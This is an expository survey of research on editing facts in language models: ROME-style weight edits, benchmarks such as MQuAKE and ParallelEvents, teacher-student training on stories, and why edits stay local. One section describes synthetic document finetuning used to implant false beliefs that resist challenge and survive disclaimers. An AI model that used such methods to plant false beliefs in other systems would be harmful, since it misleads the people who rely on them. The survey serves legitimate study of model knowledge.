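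The layer in which an edit is made also matters. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same older model, using questions that combine two facts, such as which country the world's tallest building is in. An edit can change the first fact, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and the answer is France, or the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. Edits to the first fact worked better in an early layer (28.3 percent of answers were right with edits in layer 5, and 3.3 percent in layer 20), while edits to the second worked better in a late one (3.9 percent in layer 5, and 10 percent in layer 20). This is roughly what one would expect if the model has to find the building before it can look up the country. Late edits also often failed when the researchers only reworded the question about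 the edited fact.

A ROME edit normally goes into one layer, and the person making it can't know where in a chain of facts later questions will use the edited fact. He and colleagues therefore copied each edit into six layers. The average score on two-step questions rose from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, for which accuracy reached 39.8 percent. Accuracy for edits to the first fact fell slightly. But on CounterFact, the share of similar subjects that the model still got right fell from 76.3 to 17 percent, and its writing became repetitive.

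### If James Watt created WALL-E

In one invented case, MQuAKE changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer, and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. It then asks in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

Someone who read that James Watt created *WALL-E* would probably assume this was a different James Watt, who worked in animation. That assumption is sensible given everything else the reader knows, but it leads to the wrong answer.

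Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, make the general objection that many benchmark edits contradict a large number of facts that are left unedited. In one example, an edit places the United Kingdom in Oceania. A question about the likely winners of the next European football championship then has no clear answer, because the model retains its knowledge of British teams in European football.

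Zheng and colleagues roughly measured how entrenched the edited facts are by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the old object. The United Kingdom and Europe, for example, appear together in 120,340 articles. In MQuAKE's invented edits, 38 percent of the pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 10 percent in CounterFact.

They report that Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86 percent of related questions correctly after edits to such entrenched facts, and they blame the contradictions. The figure is hard to use because the paper's main text says that the researchers finetuned the model on the edits, while its appendix says that they put the edits in the prompt. If the appendix is right, the result doesn't show what happens when a fact is edited in the weights. The researchers also give no score for plausible edits on matching questions, which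 would be needed to show that the contradictions caused the failures.

Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, instead describes 41 fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including elections, a football World Cup and natural disasters. For example, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. Language models drafted the events, and human reviewers checked them for consistency, such as whether a storm's severity matched its wind speed and whether any two disasters shared a place and time. The reviewers had to correct about 35 percent of the entries. Because the events lie in the future, they contradict little that a model has learned, and later models can't have read about how they turned out. The questions test single facts, chains averaging about three facts, or likely consequences that the description doesn't state.

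### What remains when the updates are plausible

ROME, MEMIT and two later editors, WISE and AlphaEdit, did badly on ParallelEvents too. After each had inserted 542 facts into Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered between 1.5 and 9.2 percent of the questions correctly. But this hardly tests ripple effects, because the model couldn't recall the new facts themselves either (after ROME's edits, it answered 6.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly). Most of the people, storms and places were new to the model, whereas these editors change what a model associates with a subject it already knows. ROME was also designed for one edit at a time.

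When Zheng and colleagues put all 542 new facts in the prompt, Llama correctly answered 92.9 percent of the single-fact questions, 53.5 percent of the chains and 29.3 percent of the questions about consequences. So even with a coherent set of new facts, the model was still much better at repeating a fact than at using it. Some of that difference must come from the difficulty of the questions, since chains of three facts are hard for a model of this size even when no facts have changed.

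For edits to the weights, MQuAKE provides the best answer to the objection that the edited premises are incoherent, because some of its edits are real changes, such as Sunak replacing Johnson. After ROME made these edits, GPT-J recalled every one but directly answered only 0.3 percent of the chain questions, compared with 7.4 percent for the invented edits. Incoherent premises can't explain that result, though the real changes cover only six relations, all about who holds which position, and GPT-J is a small model from 2021. The damage also depends on the editor. With written reasoning, GPT-J answered 38.2 percent of the same questions after MEND edits, which is much better than after ROME edits but below the 46.8 percent it scored before editing.

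Success is also possible when the premises are strange. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 invented edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model then correctly answered 76 percent of the new questions whose answers should have changed, but only 10 percent of those whose answers should have stayed the same. Adding examples of facts to leave alone raised the two scores to 77 and 52 percent. This was further training on many questions from the same benchmark, so it was a much heavier intervention than a ROME edit. For ParallelEvents, they combined such pairs with training on machine-written news articles about the events. Llama then correctly answered 84.3 percent of the questions about consequences but only 44.2 percent of the chains, fewer than with all the facts in its prompt.

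### Editing a memory that is separate by design

Editing methods have improved since 2022 at inserting facts and limiting the damage edits cause. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts each weight change to directions that don't affect a chosen set of other facts. MoEEdit adapts this approach to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each token.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits a different component, an extra table of vectors that some recent models, among them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, look up by short sequences of tokens. When the last few tokens of the text so far match an entry, the model adds that entry's vector to its computation. EngramEdit changes only these entries. It has the model reword the fact in four ways, finds a change in the looked-up vectors that makes the model produce the new object for all the wordings,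 and divides that change among the entries those wordings use. Entries that much other text also uses get smaller changes.

Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, nearly half of them in the table. After 2,000 CounterFact edits with EngramEdit, the model rated the new object as more likely than the old one in 99.5 percent of the original prompts and 97 percent of reworded ones. With MoEEdit, it did so in 99.1 percent of the original prompts but only 67.1 percent of the reworded ones. Accuracy on facts about similar subjects fell only slightly with EngramEdit, from 86.8 percent to 85.2 percent.

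They then applied the edits from 3,000 invented MQuAKE cases. The table shows the percentage of chain questions the model answered, first directly and then with written reasoning. UnKE is another recent editor, designed for facts in free text.

| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 7.9 → 12.6 | 2.1 → 3.6 | 7.8 → 9.7 |
| UnKE | 4.1 → 5.5 | 4.2 → 4.6 | 6.2 → 9.6 |
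| MoEEdit | 3.0 → 0.6 | 2.6 → 0.3 | 3.3 → 0.3 |
| EngramEdit | 9.5 → 36.9 | 2.8 → 20.1 | 5.5 → 15.1 |

When the model had to answer directly, EngramEdit was hardly better than plain finetuning. Almost all of its advantage came when the model wrote out its reasoning first, and one of the cases suggests why. Two edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and make Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state. The model is then asked who is head of state of the country where Santos holds citizenship. The question doesn't contain the words "United Kingdom", so a model that answers immediately doesn't look up the edited entry for them. If the model first writes that Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom, those words are in the text, and it can use the entry in the next step.

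The new facts seem to be stored in those entries. When Cai and colleagues switched off the changes belonging to one CounterFact fact, the model mostly stopped giving the new answer, while switching off the same number of unrelated changes had no effect. The model could still combine edited facts stored in separate entries, as long as it wrote down the name linking one to the next. Even so, it got almost two thirds of the two-fact chains wrong.

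## Does training on text about a new fact make the change spread further?

An editing method such as ROME works from a single sentence, whereas models normally learn a fact from many texts. They learn where the Eiffel Tower stands from guidebooks, novels and news reports, many of which take its location for granted while discussing something else. Researchers can imitate this for a false claim by generating thousands of such texts and training a model on them. The change then usually spreads much further than it does after an edit, but how far depends on what the texts contain and how plausible the claim is.

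### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Researchers call this method synthetic document finetuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) first choose a claim, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then write several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and some consequences.

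The description can answer questions that a sentence that only states the new fact leaves open. One of their claims is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. That alone doesn't determine the length of the year, because a suitable new gravitational constant could keep Earth's year at 365 days. Mars's year would then lengthen from 1.9 Earth years to 2.3, because the period of a circular orbit would grow with the square of its radius instead of the power 3/2. Whoever writes the description can decide which of these things happen.

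Next, a language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. These came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80.

Finally, they train the model to predict these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, token by token. Each synthetic document opens with a short tag, which the model receives as input but isn't trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to mention the claim where it's irrelevant. After training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding the tag and the web pages makes this less common but doesn't eliminate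 it.

### How deep does an implanted belief go?

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and some misreported earlier news. Others were plausible technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" claims, like the one about gravity, contradicted basic knowledge.

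They compared document training with prompting and AlphaEdit. The prompt asserted the claim and was the most convincing of 20 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence edits. They measured what they call belief depth: whether a model uses the claim in related contexts, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

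The tests of use in related contexts were tasks that never mentioned the false claim. A model that had learned the false baking temperature might have to program a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery, or make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from a chain of guesses) of how much bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and skipped ambiguous answers.

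Document training and prompting both did well on these tasks, except with the egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage because it replaces one short object with another, and many of the claims don't fit that form.

One of the Fermi estimates shows how hard such answers are to interpret. The implanted claim was that a fictional Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The models had to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. Such programmes would presumably be more popular if the claim were true.

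| Model | Programmes | Students in each | Yearly tuition | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
| Told in the prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

(The highest estimate also allows for students who drop out and adds $12.7 million from research partnerships.)

The model trained on documents gave the Fibonacci research as a reason for the programmes' growth. The prompted model did too, but its estimate was almost the same as that of the edited model, which didn't mention Fibonacci. Evidently, a model can mention a claim without the claim affecting its answer, and a judge who checks only which version of the world an answer fits could count the answer as a success either way. Since document training also makes models mention the claim somewhat too readily,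 the scores for related contexts may overstate propagation. The document-trained model's higher estimate could also be chance, as this is only one answer from each model.

Models held on to false claims more firmly when they had been trained on documents than when they had been prompted. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 by 52 to 48 percent, when they had rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told the models that somebody had just trained them on something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models said it had failed. For most kinds of claim, document-trained models also kept to the false version through four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B switched between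 the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

However, a belief can resist challenge without spreading to related facts. A premise in a prompt is normally temporary, so it is sensible for a model to drop it when told to say what it really believes. Models also often abandoned the implanted belief when a simulated web search returned the true account. Unaltered models were about as easily swayed by a false account, so this is more evidence of how models treat search results than of how firmly they held the implanted beliefs.

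To look for internal differences, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. After either document training or prompting, the classifiers mostly labelled the implanted claims true and the facts those claims replaced false, again with exceptions for the egregious claims.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They trained new classifiers to pick out the false ones, then tested them on subjects left out of the training. The classifiers caught most false claims but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. The model may not have disbelieved the claims they caught. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have picked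 up on that instead.

Plausibility affected almost every result. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim took hold. Models still rejected the egregious claims in some tests. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage that stated it.

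The method implanted six test claims in larger models at least as readily as in smaller ones, across several families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

### What finetuning misses and prompting catches

In those tests, a well-written prompt got the model to apply a claim in related contexts about as well as training on 20 million tokens did. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* examines why ordinary finetuning does worse. Its experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash used invented information, so the model could not rely on facts it had already learned.

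One set of 3,600 sentences described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model a description and had it choose among four possible names. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After finetuning on them, its accuracy was near zero, much worse than guessing. The finetuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. It had learned where in a sentence certain names occur, and this pattern overrode any use it could have made of the facts.

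The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger structure. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense (dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes"), and described them in 2,200 short articles. After finetuning, the model did better than chance at reversing a statement, perhaps because other facts supported the right answer. For example, one text may say only that birds include eagles, but if another says that eagles have wings, the model can use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Prompting still worked better overall. But when the text gave only the larger category something belonged to, inferring the rest was hard with either method.

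*New News* found a substantial gap of the same kind using hypothetical but plausible news about mathematics, coding, scientific discoveries, leaderboards and events. Answering its questions correctly required both taking in the news and working out its consequences.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, report an even worse result for training on text. They simulated realistic changes in the world, produced collections of evidence for them, and trained two strong models on that evidence. With the best of the standard methods, the models correctly answered fewer than 2 percent of the questions that required reasoning from an update. In their own method, the model generates reminders of what it has memorised and is trained to predict the new text with those reminders in view. The method improved direct recall by up to 25.4 percent.

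The success of synthetic documents does not necessarily contradict Li and Goyal's result. Slocum and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of documents about one claim, and their judge only had to decide which of two versions of the world an answer fitted better. A model's answers can fit the right version better even when the model cannot derive a specific answer from it.

### Practice in using a new fact

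Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that a model should learn a new fact by solving problems that require it. They start with a short news story that explains the change, such as the appointment of a fictional Robert Sterling as chief executive of McDonald's. The model that is to learn the fact then writes questions that use it as an intermediate step. For example, it might ask for the slogan of the company that Sterling leads. Given the invented fact that Martin Luther King Jr. was a citizen of Vietnam, it asked which animal replaces the Rabbit in the zodiac of King's country. (It is the Cat.)

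One copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, and about nine times out of ten it doesn't see the story. The training minimises

D_KL( p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q) )

Here q is the question, c is the story, r is a response, and θ and θ′ are the weights of the teacher and the student. D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities for possible responses are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. Since the student usually can't copy from the story, it has to store the information in its weights. *New News* supports hiding the story, because it found that models learned the news less well when it stayed in view during training on rewordings or questions.

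Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 38 realistic changes, mostly new national leaders and company heads with fictional names, and on 341 invented edits from MQuAKE. They first removed edits with impossible geography, such as a United Kingdom in Oceania, and any chain that the model couldn't answer with the old facts. The table shows the percentage of chains the model answered correctly, first directly and then with written reasoning. "Answers" means the student learned only the teacher's final answers, and "reasoning" means it learned the teacher's reasoning as well.

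| Method | Realistic changes, existing chains | Realistic changes, several new facts | Invented edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 → 3.6 | 15.6 → 20.8 | 17.6 → 14.2 |
| Finetuning on reworded direct questions | 86.5 → 83.5 | 36.5 → 37.5 | 23.7 → 27.1 |
| Teacher, direct questions (answers) | 88.7 → 92.0 | 62.5 → 84.4 | 36.0 → 41.8 |
| Teacher, direct questions (reasoning) | – → 44.4 | – → 45.8 | – → 60.8 |
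| Teacher, multi-step questions (answers) | 93.8 → 94.4 | 71.9 → 99.0 | 89.0 → 43.6 |
| Teacher, multi-step questions (reasoning) | – → 89.8 | – → 58.3 | – → 83.0 |

AlphaEdit failed even on plausible changes, such as a new chief executive. After the edits, Qwen3 gave the new fact 96.5 percent of the time when it answered directly but 17.5 percent of the time when it reasoned first. One edit replaced Estonia's president with a fictional Marek Lepp, but when asked about the president, the edited model reasoned its way to the real one, Alar Karis. On the same question, the model finetuned on direct questions recalled Lepp, but then reasoned that his term had ended in 2021 and named an invented successor.

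With multi-step practice, written reasoning helped on the realistic changes but hurt on the invented ones, where the score of the student trained only on final answers fell from 89 to 43.6 percent. In one case, this student recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional, and went back to what it had learned before. Thaw was an American heir who died in 1947, and Bhardwaj is an Indian film director born in 1965. Gao and colleagues think such reversals happen because the edits are implausible, and give "The official language of Japan is Swedish" as another edit that strongly conflicts with what the model has learned.

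Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well raised the score to 83 percent, perhaps because it gave the student examples of how to accept the strange fact and reason from it. But it made results worse on the realistic changes. In one failure, the model was comparing the surnames of the British prime minister and the head of McDonald's when it repeated a line from a training question about who sells Chicken McNuggets and lost track of the comparison.

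Stories worked better than bare statements of fact in most of the tests. The difference was largest for students that had learned the teacher's reasoning: their score on the invented edits fell from 83 to 4 percent when bare facts replaced the stories. Gao and colleagues found that a teacher given a bare fact often wrote that it would go along with the fact because the user wanted it to. The student may therefore have learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

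Differences in the prompts could also explain part of the drop. In the bare-fact version, the student's prompt always included an instruction saying that "the fact given above" was the most recent knowledge, even when the fact itself was hidden. The test questions had no such instruction. In the story version, the instruction was removed along with the story, so training looked more like testing. Bare facts also weren't always worse. When the student learned only final answers and replied directly, it scored 95.2 percent with bare facts and 93.8 percent with stories on the existing chains about realistic changes.

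### Training the editor, or moving facts out of the model

Gao and colleagues have to write questions for every new fact and train on them, which took 0.1 to 0.6 hours of graphics-processor time per fact for Qwen3. *PropMEND* (2025) is meant to avoid this by instead training the editor, a second network that works out each change of weights. MEND also uses such a network, but PropMEND trains it on how well the edited model answers questions that depend on the new fact. If this works, the editor should learn how to make changes spread in general, so nobody has to write out the consequences of each new fact.

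The method worked well on a Llama model with 1 billion weights for familiar kinds of edit, but much less well for other kinds. The table compares the edited model's scores on questions that depend on the new fact with the same model's scores when the fact was in its prompt.

| Test questions | No new fact | Fact in the prompt | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the editor's training | 8.3 | 38.1 | 76.7 |
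| New people, places and so on | 7.1 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| New relations | 8.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| Both new | 10.9 | 31.7 | 18.3 |

When everything was new, the trained editor did only a little better than no edit, and it lowered the score on questions that the edit shouldn't affect, from 90.7 to 77.5. A model this small is poor at using its prompt, so with a larger one the editor would probably have a higher baseline to match.

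*KARLA* (2026) instead keeps facts out of the weights. It trains a language model to write special tokens that trigger a query to a knowledge base, a collection of facts stored as subject, relation and object. The model gets details such as names and dates from the knowledge base as it writes. People can then change a fact by editing its entry, without retraining the model.

Whether the change then spreads depends on what else the knowledge base contains. If somebody changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome but leaves an entry that places the Tower in France, the model would still answer that it is in France, just as it would if the two facts were stored separately in its weights. The model also has to detect when a question requires a lookup, since its weights may still hold the old facts.

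Keeping facts outside the weights also means that each answer takes more computation. Gao and colleagues compared their method with RippleCoT, which finds stored facts and adds them to the prompt along with worked examples. RippleCoT's prompts averaged 775 tokens, compared with 32 for the model that had learned the facts. RippleCoT was also more likely to give wrong answers about facts that hadn't changed, because the added material interfered.

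### Wording, consequences or practice?

Rewording the same text about a new fact does little by itself to spread the change to the fact's more distant consequences. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Using more prompts made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it made them much better at practical tasks, causal consequences and Fermi estimates.

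The apparent authority of the documents mattered much less. Citing famous institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference. Even when documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the models' belief weakened only for the egregious claims.

Varied documents about a new fact also state some of its consequences. A safety manual for bakeries and a guide to maintaining ovens would state different consequences of a higher baking temperature. A model trained on both might later repeat what it had read about bakeries without working anything out. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* deliberately added consequences to the training text, by having a model write rewordings, reversals and inferences from it. Finetuning on the enlarged text often did better than putting the original facts in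 the prompt. This is a useful way to get correct answers, but a correct answer about a consequence that was in the training text doesn't show that the change has spread by itself.

Practice questions have the same drawback, since every answer is a consequence. But Gao and colleagues used the same stories, teacher and training method for both of their question sets, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of practice. With written reasoning, students that had practised only direct questions scored 92 percent on existing chains about realistic changes, almost as high as the 94.4 percent after multi-step practice. Among students that had learned the teacher's reasoning, multi-step practice raised the score on the invented edits from 60.8 to 83 percent.

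The questions that combined several new facts are the clearest evidence that practice carries over to new problems. Each practice question focused on one new fact, so the student is unlikely to have seen the answers to the combined questions. For students that had learned only final answers, multi-step practice raised the score on these questions from 84.4 to 99 percent. There were only 32 of them, so the gain is about five questions. One student that had practised direct questions merged two news stories and concluded that Robert Sterling ran both McDonald's and the United States.

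Training on reworded versions of a question about the new fact can be enough to make the change spread if the change is believable and the chain is short. After finetuning on dozens of versions of the direct question, Qwen3 reached 86.5 percent accuracy on the existing chains about realistic changes. The same training gave Llama 3.1 70B a similar score but reduced its accuracy on neighbouring facts from 97.1 to 20.1 percent.

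The best-supported way to improve answers to harder questions is to train the model to combine the new fact with old knowledge. The training text can be questions and answers, or synthetic documents in which engineers, teachers or journalists reason from the fact. It is less clear how well such documents prepare a model for exact chains of reasoning, because in Slocum and colleagues' tests of related contexts, the judge decided only which version of the world an answer fitted better.

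## Why does a change in the weights stay local?

Most edits carry over to other wordings of the same sentence but not to related facts. The usual explanation is that an edit or a training step changes only the weights that help produce one answer, and the model may use other weights to produce a second answer that depends on the first. A logical connection between two facts does not directly cause a change in one to reach the other.

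### Keys and values

The picture of a feed-forward layer as a memory, which ROME relies on, comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the layer's output for a token's vector x as a sum:

FF(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

Each key kᵢ responds to some pattern in the text so far. The function f turns negative matches into zero, and a strong match adds a large amount of the value vᵢ, which can make certain next tokens more likely. (What ROME calls the Tower's key is the whole list of these match scores, f(x · k₁), f(x · k₂) and so on.)

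To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes.

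Each layer combines many stored values to make a prediction, rather than looking up one fact in one place. A typical text activated hundreds of keys in every layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes memory retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

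In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of the computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J to trace how the models recall a fact. They describe three steps. First, the feed-forward parts of the early layers add many associations to the vector for the last token of the subject's name, so that the vector for "Iron Man" comes to contain "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Information from the words for the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, the attention parts of later layers pick out the attribute that fits the relation.

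Switching off ten early feed-forward parts of GPT-2 removed about 88 percent of the associations from the subject's vector, while switching off the attention parts removed less than 30 percent. But the attention parts may also store facts, because in 30 to 39 percent of the cases where they supplied the answer, their own weights linked the subject to it. The middle layers that ROME edits are therefore only one of the places where a model holds facts.

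### Paris in one sentence, France in another

If the Eiffel Tower's vector collects whatever the training texts associate with the name, it can contain Paris and France as separate associations. A model can learn "France" from a text that calls the Tower France's most famous monument and never mentions Paris. An edit to the Tower's city then leaves its country unchanged.

*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such a direct link a shortcut. In the paper's example, a model has separately learned that the next Olympic Games are in Japan and that they are in Asia. After an edit changes the country to France, the model may still answer "Asia" when asked for the continent.

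In 3,000 chains of facts from MQuAKE, more than two thirds of the pairs formed by the first subject and the final answer appear together in at least one Wikipedia paragraph. "Twitter" and "United States of America" share a paragraph 35,435 times, so a model could give the nationality of Twitter's chief executive without knowing who that is.

Ju and colleagues then edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods. In 15 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the model and method, the edited model could recall each separate fact but still gave the old final answer to at least one of three wordings of the question. The cases where it gave the old answer to all three involved pairs that appear together especially often, as one would expect if shortcuts were responsible.

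Removing the shortcut reduces old answers more than it increases right ones. Ju and colleagues switched off the neurons behind the direct answer in LLaMA-2, for pairs that appear together more than ten times. This reduced old answers after ROME edits from 32.1 to 25.4 percent, but raised right answers only from 17.7 to 19.2 percent. Even without the direct link from the Eiffel Tower to France, the model still has to get from Rome to Italy to answer correctly.

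A shortcut can also exist without determining the answer. *CaKE* (2025) reports a test of Llama 3 8B on questions it could answer even with the first relation left out, a sign that it had a shortcut. After AlphaEdit changed the first fact, the model gave the new final answer in about 65 percent of these cases, so it must often have used the intermediate fact.

### What one training step does to another fact

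Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Write θ for the weights and g_A for the gradient of the loss on fact A. A training step on A moves every weight a little way against the gradient, with η setting the size of the step:

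θ_new = θ − η g_A

Fact B has its own loss, L_B, with its own gradient, g_B. For a small step, the loss on B becomes approximately

L_B(θ_new) ≈ L_B(θ) − η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If A and B depend on entirely different weights, every term is zero and the step on A does not change B.

A hypothetical model with three weights is trained on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" with a step size of 0.1. The gradients below are invented for illustration.

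| Sentence | Gradient | Dot product with the trained sentence | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | −0.5 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Italy | (0, 1, 2) | 1 | −0.1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome | (2, 1, 1) | 5 | −0.5 |
| The Louvre is in Paris | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The "Italy" sentence follows from the trained one, given that Rome is in Italy, but gets only a fifth of the benefit because the two sentences share one weight. The negated sentence contradicts the trained one but benefits just as much, because it uses nearly the same words and weights.

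ROME calculates its change to the weights differently, but the effect on another subject still depends on how much that subject's key overlaps with the Tower's.

A change can still spread to logically related facts. If a model always found the Tower's country through its city, both answers would depend on the weights that supply the city, so a change to those weights could affect both. Under the formula, though, the model has to work this way already. Training on one sentence doesn't include a check of what else would have to be true.

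### Gradient similarity and three odd cases

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this idea on real models. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients for an original fact x and a related fact y before any edit:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

∇P is the gradient of the probability that the model gives to an answer. The cosine is the dot product of two gradients divided by both their lengths, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their size. Using the loss instead of the probability would give the same cosine. In the invented example, the cosine is 0.2 for the sentence about Italy and 0.91 for the negated sentence.

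Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts from RippleEdits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. One edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, so the expected answer about his language changes from English to Arabic. They compared GradSim with how much the edit raised the probability of the new answers to related questions, and with how often the model gave those answers. The correlation reached 0.85.

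The correlation is high, but the data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to edits that worked and edits that didn't. A difference between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. They also acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation.

Qin and colleagues found three examples of the strange behaviour that the gradient argument predicts. In one, the edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, so raising the probability of one raised the other at nearly the same rate.

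The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. The edit had affected a related question, but it made the models more likely to repeat the edited word than to give the language that follows from the edited fact.

Edits also failed to carry over between languages in Baichuan, a model trained on both Chinese and English. After an edit in one language, it often still gave the old answer in the other, and the gradients for the two versions of a fact had almost no similarity. The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to low gradient similarity, but the negation failure comes from similarity that is too high.

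Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability for facts that an edit should leave alone, such as DiCaprio's other personal details. They take this as a sign that their measure is specific to ripple effects. But the result fits badly with the argument that spread depends on shared weights and not on logic, because facts that share many weights with the edited one should then change even when the edit should leave them alone.

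### The reversal curse

In the simplest case, a change fails to spread between two ways of asking about the same fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on the sentences about Daphne Barrington and other invented celebrities that later researchers reused with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Thirty facts gave the name first and 30 gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. More facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that facts can be reversed.

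| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training text put the name before the description, a model given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and other settings made no difference. Yet a model like GPT-4 can easily reverse such a fact when the prompt states it.

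Berglund and colleagues found something similar with real people. When they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named them 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it answered correctly 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but texts that start from a celebrity's parent are presumably rare.

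*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement. From "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", a model should infer that Paris contains the Eiffel Tower, not that Paris is in the Eiffel Tower.

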